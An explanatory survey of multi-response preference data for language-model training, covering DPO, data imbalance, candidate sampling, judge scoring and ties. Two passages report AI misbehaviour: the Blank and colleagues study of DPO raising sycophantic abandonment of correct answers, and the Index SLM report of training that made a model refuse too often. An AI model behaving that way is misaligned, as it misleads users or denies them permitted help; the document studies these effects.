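# Preference Data with Several Responses per Prompt: How It Is Built, Why It Is Imbalanced, and What That Does to Training

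## Preference data with several responses per prompt

Preference data record which responses to a prompt a person or a model judged better than others. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches a language model to produce text, and training on preference data then moves it toward the answers people want. The simplest record holds one prompt and two responses, a better one and a worse one. Many datasets hold four, eight or more responses per prompt, so a prompt can have unequal numbers of good and bad responses.

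### What one record holds

A record consists of a prompt, $n$ responses to it, and a judgement on those responses. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, write it as a triple $(x, \mathbf{y}, \psi)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $\mathbf{y} = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is the list of responses and $\psi = (\psi_1, \dots, \psi_n)$ is a list of labels between 0 and 1, higher for better responses. When $n = 2$, the record is an ordinary preference pair.

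The judgement comes in different forms. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four continuations of a text and had them pick the best, so each record held a prompt, four responses and the number of the chosen response. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected full rankings of four to nine responses for InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models fine-tuned from GPT-3. Scores carry more detail than rankings. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains 63,967 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of it. Other datasets only label each response as accepted or rejected.

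The scores determine the ranking, and the ranking and a cut-off determine the two groups, but not the reverse. Liu and colleagues compare a list of three responses labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with another labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both lists have the same ranking, although the first separates a very good response from a very bad one and the second is close to a three-way tie.

Before training, a labelling rule uses the judgement to mark some responses as ones the loss should make more likely and others as ones it should make less likely. The first kind are called *preferred* (many papers write "chosen") and the second *dispreferred* ("rejected"). A dispreferred response may still be a good answer, because the label depends on the rule and on the responses it was compared with.

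An invented record has one prompt and eight responses, with scores of 9, 8, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.6. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and 27 of those have a winner, since the two 4s tie. A dataset of single pairs keeps one of the 27. According to *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024), standard practice is to keep only the best and worst responses, which here are the 9 and the 1. The other six are discarded, including the 8. The widely used "binarized" version of UltraFeedback is built slightly differently, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes. The highest-scoring of four responses becomes the preferred one, and one of the other three is picked at random as the dispreferred one. Neither method keeps the scores, so a pair scored 9 and 1 is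 recorded in the same format as a pair scored 5 and 4.

### Why developers collect more than two responses

When people judge responses, most of their effort goes into reading. Ziegler and colleagues offered labellers four responses instead of two because they have to read and understand the prompt only once. Ouyang and colleagues likewise had labellers rank several responses to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so ranking four responses yields 6 and ranking nine yields 36.

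Collecting several responses per prompt can also save computation, because a model can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every response it samples. Liu and colleagues cite this efficiency as a reason to work with lists. Training can share the prompt in a similar way. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) places both responses of a pair after a single copy of their prompt, and reports training up to 1.5 times faster on datasets where sequences are long and the prompt makes up a large share of them.

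The extra comparisons are less useful than the same number of independent ones, because they share a prompt and responses. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, their reward model (a model trained to give a response a numerical quality score) overfitted within a single pass over the data. Each response had been used in as many as $K-1$ separate updates. They then treated all comparisons from one prompt as a single training example and divided the loss by the number of comparisons. This removed the overfitting and cut the computation to one pass of the model per response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the division keeps prompts with more responses from contributing more to the total loss merely because they generate more pairs. Without it, a prompt with nine ranked responses would count six times as much as a prompt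 with four.

### From a comparison to a loss

To train on comparisons one needs a model of how they come about. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, in which the chance that one response beats another depends on a hidden quality score:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers the first. The reward $r(x, y)$ is a number for the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $r_1$ short for $r(x, y_1)$ and $r_2$ for $r(x, y_2)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. The probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ depends only on the difference between the rewards. If the scores in the invented record were rewards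 of this kind, a judge would pick the 9 over the 8 about 73% of the time and the 9 over the 1 in all but about 3 cases in 10,000. Real scores may not be on that scale, so a judge's "9" does not imply any particular win rate.

The older way to use this model has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model toward high reward. The model in training is the *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. A frozen copy of its starting point, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as an anchor, and the training objective charges a penalty for moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They start from a known result about the policy $\pi^*$ that best trades reward against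 this penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The constant $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is a nuisance, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every response the model could write. But it depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt have the same $Z(x)$, and in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference of rewards, it cancels. What remains is the *implicit reward*:

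$$\hat{r}_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the reference model gives to it, and $\beta$ is the same constant as before. The implicit reward is zero for every response at the start of training. It becomes positive if the response gets more likely and negative if the response gets less likely.

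Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, puts implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the policy to give the recorded preferences a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) \big) \Big]$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ (for "winner"), the dispreferred one is $y_l$ ("loser"), $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the dispreferred one. The implicit rewards are then about $+0.07$ and $-0.07$, and the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626. This drop is small for a fourfold change in relative probability, so when $\beta$ is small, the policy can change a lot before the loss flattens out.

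The weight a pair gets in the gradient depends on how well the policy already orders its two responses. A gradient step on the loss raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w))$. The $\sigma$ factor is near 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, and near 0 when they put it in the right order by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero, so the factor is one half. A response's *starting push* is the gradient of the loss with respect to its implicit reward at this point. For a single pair, it is one half upward for the preferred response and one half downward for the dispreferred one.

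DPO is a *pairwise* objective. Its loss takes one preferred and one dispreferred response at a time, so a record with eight responses must first be split into pairs. A *listwise* objective puts all eight implicit rewards into one loss, using the responses' ranking, their scores, or their division into two sets. Losses that use the ranking are often based on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. Objectives for single responses compare each implicit reward with that response's own label or score. The simplest one that Liu and colleagues test is the squared difference between the two. Because these losses don't compare two responses, $Z(x)$ doesn't cancel, and they need another way to set the zero point of the implicit reward.

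### Imbalance in number, in length and in gradient

Imbalance here means unequal numbers of preferred and dispreferred responses, for one prompt or over a whole dataset. The ratio is written preferred:dispreferred, and it depends on the labelling rule as well as the scores. For the eight scores in the invented record, marking only the top response as preferred gives 1:7, while splitting the responses at the mean score gives 3:5.

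*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports a dataset with 2,357 accepted and 5,329 rejected responses over 2,243 prompts, a ratio of about 1:2.3. Nearly 96% of the prompts have exactly one accepted response, while most have two or three rejected ones, because the annotators rejected the output of several models for each prompt. The dataset yields 5,386 preference pairs. Each pair has one accepted and one rejected response, so the pairs are balanced by count, but only because accepted responses are repeated. The average accepted response appears in about 2.3 pairs and the average rejected response in only one. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the accepted response, so accepted and rejected responses also differ in source. Anyone measuring the effect of the ratio on this dataset would have to separate it from the effect of the source.

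Researchers also speak of imbalance, or bias, when preferred and dispreferred responses differ in length, which can happen even in a dataset of strict pairs, where the two kinds are equal in number. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues found that the responses people preferred were on average about 5% longer than the dispreferred ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and about 8% longer in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise finds that the two responses in most pairs of the Anthropic data have nearly the same length. Yet the models that Park and colleagues trained with plain DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A difference of a few percent can hardly explain that alone. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes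 part of the problem to the loss, whose optimization it describes as itself sensitive to length. This is plausible, since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), and a longer response adds more terms. Equalizing the counts of preferred and dispreferred responses would not remove this sensitivity.

A third usage, "gradient imbalance", is the easiest to confuse with the first because both concern how strongly training acts on preferred and dispreferred responses. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a single pair. After some training, the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10 and the dispreferred one 0.02. The slope of $\log P$ is $1/P$, so the gradient with respect to probability is proportional to 10 for the preferred response and 50 for the dispreferred one. On this measure,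 DPO pushes the dispreferred response's probability down five times as hard as it pushes the preferred response's probability up, and the gap widens as the policy grows more confident. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the term in the same sense and derives a modified loss under which the gap shrinks during training.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's gradients are equal with respect to log-probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which the loss reaches through the log-probabilities with equal weights, so the fivefold ratio depends partly on which variable one differentiates by. Their remedy multiplies the preferred response's coefficient by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap. They compared it with DPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ by length-controlled win rate, which is the share of prompts in the AlpacaEval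 2 benchmark on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a baseline's, adjusted for length. The remedy did better in 13 of the 16. Its best run scored 48.3% against 46.4% for the best DPO run, a gap about the size of the 1.8-point standard deviation reported for each figure. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, DPO scored slightly higher, with overlapping confidence intervals.

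## Sampling the candidate responses

Dataset builders decide which prompts to use, which models answer them, how many responses to collect per prompt and how much randomness to allow in sampling. These decisions limit what scoring can achieve later, because a judge can't find a useful difference among eight responses that are all equally good.

### Prompts, numbers and temperature

Most prompts come from existing collections. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues took prompts from six public datasets. They included 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, and every training question from two datasets about truthfulness. A model doesn't always improve most in the subjects that supply the most prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an experiment in which adding coding prompts lowered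 scores on coding benchmarks. The developers' explanation is that the subject of a prompt doesn't determine how the two responses to it differ.

A prompt also has to be hard enough for the responses to differ. For the reinforcement learning of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the OLMo 3 developers sampled eight responses per prompt and dropped every prompt that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time (at least six of the eight attempts). When all eight responses earn the same mark, comparing them yields no training signal, and the same problem arises with preference pairs.

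The number of responses per prompt limits how many pairs a dataset can hold, and more responses tend to widen the gap between the best and the worst. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt and 340,025 pairs, or about 5.3 of a possible six per prompt. *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese dataset from the groups M-A-P and 2077AI, has 92,784 queries, with responses generated by 15 models, eight of which also served as judges. It draws pairs at random and keeps those whose scores differ by more than 2, which leaves about 1,007,000 pairs, or nearly 11 per query. Chat queries have about 19 pairs each, while the others average between five and six. Chat makes up 40% of the queries but 70% of the pairs, so training with a loss that counts every pair equally uses mostly chat data.

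When one model writes several responses to a prompt, they differ because the model picks each token at random from a probability distribution. The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability of picking it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T = 1$. These become 94% and 6% at $T = 0.5$, and 67% and 33% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and every repetition gives the same response. OLMo 3 sampled its eight responses at $T = 1$, the setting also used during training. A higher temperature gives more variety, but some of it comes from mistakes the model would rarely make in normal use.

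### A pool of different models

The simplest way to get responses of very different quality is to use very different models. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues drew models at random from a pool ranging from GPT-4 to Pythia-12B, a small open model. They also added a randomly chosen principle to the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message), so that the same model would behave differently from one prompt to the next.

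Cui and colleagues included several sizes and versions of the same model family in the pool, such as LLaMA2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that a similar style would appear sometimes in the better response and sometimes in the worse one. They did this because, if all the good responses came from one family, a policy could learn to imitate that family's style without learning what made the responses good.

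Pools have grown since then. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses 30 models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. The models in the pool may not need to be strong, however. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) divided UltraFeedback's models into top, middle and bottom groups by average score and built a dataset of 10,000 prompts from each group. It concluded that GPT-4's decisions about which response is better matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses.

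### Responses from the policy itself

A response is on-policy if the model in training, or a recent version of it, wrote it. UltraFeedback is off-policy for nearly every model trained on it. The case for on-policy data is that DPO acts directly only on the responses in its dataset. If the policy would almost never write either response in a pair, the pair corrects mistakes the policy doesn't make, and the mistakes it does make change only through generalization. *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a shift between the distribution that generated the data and the policy's own. On-policy data also go out of date as the policy changes, so developers often sample, label and train in repeated rounds.

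*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a case in which off-policy data did harm. To train their model to refuse unsafe requests, the developers first used human-written refusals as the preferred responses. These had high perplexity under the model, meaning that it assigned them low probability, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The developers then used a system prompt to make the model write its own refusals, and training on those had neither side effect.

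*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports gains from replacing the preferred responses in an existing dataset. The researchers sampled new responses from the reference model, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and trained with DPO. They then repeated the process with samples from the newly trained model. The policy's responses earned higher rewards after each round, including on prompts unlike those in training. This is limited evidence for on-policy sampling because the new preferred responses differed from the old ones in quality as well as origin, and because reward-model scores were used both to select responses and to measure success.

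A fair comparison of response sources has to use the same judge for all of them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* samples two responses per UltraFeedback prompt from the policy and labels them with PairRM, a model that compares responses. It also relabels the original off-policy pairs with PairRM, because GPT-4 had labelled them and a difference between judges could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between sources. *More is Less* (2025), which warns against multi-model data in safety training, varies the source in finer steps. In one arrangement, the policy writes all the responses and a reward model chooses among them. In others, GPT-4o or a larger model writes the preferred response and the policy writes the dispreferred one. The paper also tests having a reward model choose from the responses of up to 11 models.

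One drawback of on-policy sampling is that responses from a single model tend to be similar in quality. Xu and colleagues had Mistral-7B answer about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and grade its own answers, and more than 80% received 4 out of 5. They attribute this to the small model's poor judgement, but some of the answers may really have been similar in quality, since one model wrote them all.

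### Asking one model for good and bad answers

Xu and colleagues avoided relying on the weak judge by having the policy write both a better and a worse answer. They gave it each prompt twice, once with an instruction to write a response that deserves 10 out of 10 and once with an instruction to write one that deserves a lower score. The first answer became the preferred response and the second the dispreferred one. The training record included the original prompt but neither instruction.

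This method makes the gap in quality adjustable. The lower score was 3 in the first round of training, 5 in the second and 9 in the third, so the pairs became harder to tell apart as the policy improved. Starting from two versions of Mistral-7B, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of up to 34.5%. Both models had already gone through a round of ordinary preference training on existing data, so the result relied on some outside feedback.

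The argument that the two answers really differ in quality rests on an assumption about how a model responds to a requested score $r$:

$$\pi(y \mid x, r) \;\propto\; e^{-\gamma\,(f(x,y) - r)^2}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In this formula, $f(x,y)$ is the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\gamma$ measures how closely the model follows the request. If $\gamma$ is large, a request for a 10 gives better answers than a request for a 3. If $\gamma$ is near zero, both requests give the same distribution and the labels are close to random. The last round requires the model to tell a 9 from a 10, which a small model may well be unable to do even if it can follow a request for a 3.

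### A stronger model paired with a weaker one

Another way to avoid a judge is to have one model write every preferred response and a weaker model write every dispreferred one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a policy can learn from the difference, or "delta", between two responses even when its own responses are already better than both.

The first test counted bold section headings, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 times per answer on average. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, which trains the model to imitate them, lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers preferred over two-heading answers raised it to 81.1. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The policy learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond anything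 in the data. This is useful when developers want the difference, but DPO could also amplify one they don't want.

In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues simplified the recipe of Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data came from 271,000 prompts, responses from strong models and about $10,000 worth of scoring by GPT-4o. They kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but used Qwen 2.5 3B for all the preferred responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for all the dispreferred ones, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model itself averaged only 57.5. The original Tülu 3 data gave 63.0. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9, so the mislabelled pairs seem to have done little harm.

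Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which made it clearer how large the difference in quality needs to be. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on a scale of 1 to 5, and then levelled off. Training made the policy worse when responses from the 72B model were preferred over those from the 32B or the 14B model. In both cases, the probabilities of the preferred and the dispreferred responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour, because even the dispreferred responses were much better than its own.

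They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier defined by a list of weights. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities between the ideal weights and those of the classifier in training, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the classifier improves with high probability if

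$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the classifier's own errors. The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $N$ is usually close to zero. Most pairs of teachers therefore satisfy the condition.

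*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses and much less on the quality of the dispreferred ones. This partly agrees with Geng and colleagues, who also found smaller gains when the preferred responses came from a model much weaker than the policy. But above the policy's own level, they saw little benefit from better preferred responses.

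### Telling models apart by style

With a fixed pair of models, any habit that separates the two models also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as the use of bullet points, and suppose it appears in a share $p_c$ of the stronger model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the weaker model's. If the models write independently, someone who sees only this feature can pick the preferred response with accuracy

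$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose a stronger model always writes the preferred response and a weaker one the dispreferred response. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, a rule that looks only at bullet points can identify the preferred response with 75% accuracy. More data doesn't reduce that accuracy. Dataset-wide averages can also hide the problem, because one model may use a feature more often in mathematics and less often in chat, and a policy can learn a separate shortcut for each subject. When the responses come from a pool of models, the model with the habit writes the preferred response in some pairs and the dispreferred one in others, so the shortcut tends to cancel out. It remains if better models share a habit, such as writing longer responses.

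By the same formula, two on-policy samples start with no gap, because one model wrote both. Style can then predict the label only if the judge favours a style. Asking one model for a good answer and a bad one brings back the risk that style predicts the label, because the two instructions may produce different styles.

Experiments by Curci and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is harmful. They took a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by a judge, and regenerated the responses with fixed pairs of models. OLMo2-1B gained 4.80 points on average from the original data and lost 0.14 from the fixed pairs. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with a fixed pair than with the original data. Yet during training the policies separated preferred from dispreferred responses more easily in the fixed-pair data, as one would expect if they were relying on style.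 The original dataset had both more models and a judge, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. When Curci and colleagues added models but still labelled by size, most policies recovered part of the loss, which supports the view that a lack of diversity was one of the causes.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Geng and colleagues, who matched multi-model data on Tülu 3 and on OLMo 2 7B, where the averages were 55.0 and 54.8. The two works used different policies, pairs and benchmarks. Policy size alone can't explain the disagreement, since Curci and colleagues also trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

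### How OLMo 3 combines two sources

OLMo 3 used both a pool and a fixed pair. Its developers first updated the OLMo 2 pool with newer models to write the responses and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This brought no gain over the old data. They suspected that nearly all the new models were too good, which left little contrast between preferred and dispreferred responses. They then included responses from weaker models for every prompt and chose the lowest-scoring response as the dispreferred one. For the fixed pair, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B the dispreferred ones. The table gives the average benchmark score of a 7B development model after training on each version.

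| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer pool and judge | 55.4 |
| With weaker models added | 56.3 |
| With the lowest-scoring response as dispreferred | 57.4 |
| Fixed pair only | 57.6 |
| Fixed pair and improved pool together | 60.4 |

The final data for the chat version contain about 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. In both kinds, the preferred responses tended to be longer, so the developers removed chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. For the reasoning version, they used only the fixed pair, because too few open models showed their reasoning to form a pool.

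Length is easy to measure and filter, but other differences between the two models are not. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. Training on the fixed pair alone gave 35%, and swapping its labels gave 0.6%. Training on the pool alone raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the policy picked up this difference even though the data contain no examples of a model giving in.

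The effect doesn't seem specific to one pair of models. Across 15 pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples changed little, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so a large part of the effect depends on the contrast with the weaker model.

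## Scoring and ranking the candidates

Candidate responses become preference data only when a scorer judges them. Common scorers are people, reward models, judge models and automatic correctness checks. A labelling rule can use only the distinctions that appear in the scorer's output.

### Four kinds of scorer

People usually compare two responses at a time. For a benchmark in seven languages, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators an instruction and two responses. The annotators checked facts where necessary, chose the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. One comparison took 12 minutes on average, which costs about $5 at $25 an hour. Each instruction had five responses and therefore ten pairs, or about $50 of work. The output is a list of wins, losses and ties, which the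 developers still have to turn into a ranking if they want one.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, the reward head. The model processes the prompt and the response, and the reward head turns its internal state at the last token into one real number, such as 2.37 or −0.81, so two responses rarely get exactly the same score. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the scores have no fixed zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading them as absolute measures of quality.

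A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the prompt, the response and a rubric, and outputs a score, often a whole number from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to score replies to people seeking emotional support. The judge gave each criterion a score between 0 and 1, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each group of criteria. For concrete help, the rubric assigns about 0.2 to a vague gesture, 0.4–0.5 to a generic suggestion and 0.75–0.9 to a specific one. Because the judge's scores tended to fall in a narrow range, its prompt also included three scored examples.

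A correctness check works only where there is a known answer or a test to run. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each school mathematics problem in a set 100 times and checked the answers. Such a check gives a pass or a fail. It doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it can't rank two correct solutions, even if one explains the method far better.

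### Making one number out of several criteria

Most pipelines score a response by averaging several ratings of it. UltraFeedback's quality score is a weighted combination of GPT-4's ratings of several aspects (Guo, Yin and colleagues, *TODO*, 2024). Tu and colleagues also start with weighted averages. Their score for practical help weights concrete help at 0.35, a usable next step at 0.30 and relevance at 0.35, so a reply with 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 on these gets 0.64. A second score, computed the same way, covers emotional quality.

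The two scores $a$ and $b$ still have to become one. Tu and colleagues describe the options with the power mean:

$$M_p(a, b) = \left(\frac{a^p + b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

The parameter $p$ sets how much a weak score counts. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, as $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean $\sqrt{ab}$, and as $p$ goes to $-\infty$ it gives the smaller of the two scores. MINT uses the smaller one. Suppose a user has just lost their job. Response A lists exact steps for claiming benefits without a word of sympathy, and response B is fairly kind and fairly useful:

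| | Practical help | Emotional quality | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Response B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The average ranks A first, while the minimum ranks B first. The two rules can disagree like this only if each response wins on one criterion, because a response that is at least as good on both can't come second under either rule. In PRIMEAPE, annotators preferred different responses on different criteria in 10.2% of comparisons. Tu and colleagues made such conflicts more likely by prompting the policy for both task-focused and rapport-focused replies.

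MINT compares eight candidates per turn by their minimum, the lower of each candidate's scores on the two criteria. The candidate with the highest minimum becomes the preferred response, and the candidate with the lowest becomes the dispreferred response. MINT drops the turn if these minimums differ by less than 0.25. The dispreferred response can be equally bad on both criteria, since that also produces a low minimum, although Tu and colleagues call it the most lopsided one.

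On 406 turns from held-out support conversations, DPO on these pairs raised the average minimum score from 0.37 to 0.64. Practical help rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71. In price negotiation, with a different policy, the minimum rose from 0.583 to 0.657. The main results compare each trained policy with its starting point, not with a policy trained on pairs chosen by the average, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from taking the minimum. The same judge scored both the training candidates and the test replies. In full simulated support conversations, the trained policy began far ahead of the original Llama model but had lost its lead by the fifth turn.

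### Why ties are common

Guo and colleagues counted pairs of responses with identical quality scores. In UltraFeedback, 17.0% of 383,000 pairs were tied, counting all six pairs from each prompt's four responses. In the binarized version, 12.1% were tied. Among human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models, 29.4% were ties.

One tied pair in the binarized data comes from a question about Ninette de Valois's profession. Both responses say she was a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5. The one labelled as preferred adds "Confidence: 95%". At the start of training, DPO weights this pair the same as any other.

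Guo and colleagues changed the Bradley–Terry model so that a response wins only if its reward is higher by some margin $\alpha$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 - \alpha)$$

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the two win probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and equal rewards, each response wins about 38% of the time and 24% of comparisons are ties. When a pair is labelled as tied and its implicit rewards are equal, the gradient is zero. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions graded from 1 to 10. For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, replacing 20% of the clear pairs with tied ones lowered DPO's MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 5.55, while the modified loss scored 5.96 with the ties. On Chatbot Arena data, however, including ties raised DPO's score from 5.50 to 5.71.

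Coarse scales make ties unavoidable. If a judge uses level $k$ of a scale with probability $p_k$, two independent scores are equal with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. The inverse of this sum is the scale's effective number of levels. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 UltraFeedback responses in several formats. The table gives the results for one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

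| Format | Levels offered | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 2.0 | 78% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 60% |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 7.0 | 45% |

The finest scale adds few levels in practice because judges mostly give round numbers. DeepSeek's scores were multiples of five 99.6% of the time. When several responses tie for the top score, anyone who wants the single best one has to pick among them at random.

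Taking the minimum of several criteria produces more ties than averaging them, because the minimum ignores the higher scores. If two criteria are independent and each takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, two responses have the same average 13.6% of the time and the same minimum 26.4% of the time. Tu and colleagues break ties in the minimum by the sum of the two scores.

Another remedy is to use the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible score. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the expected score for this reason, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found it more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

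Developers can also ask the judge to compare responses directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) did this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it compared them directly. Where the separate scores tied but the reference labels did not, the direct comparisons agreed with the reference labels 78.5% of the time.

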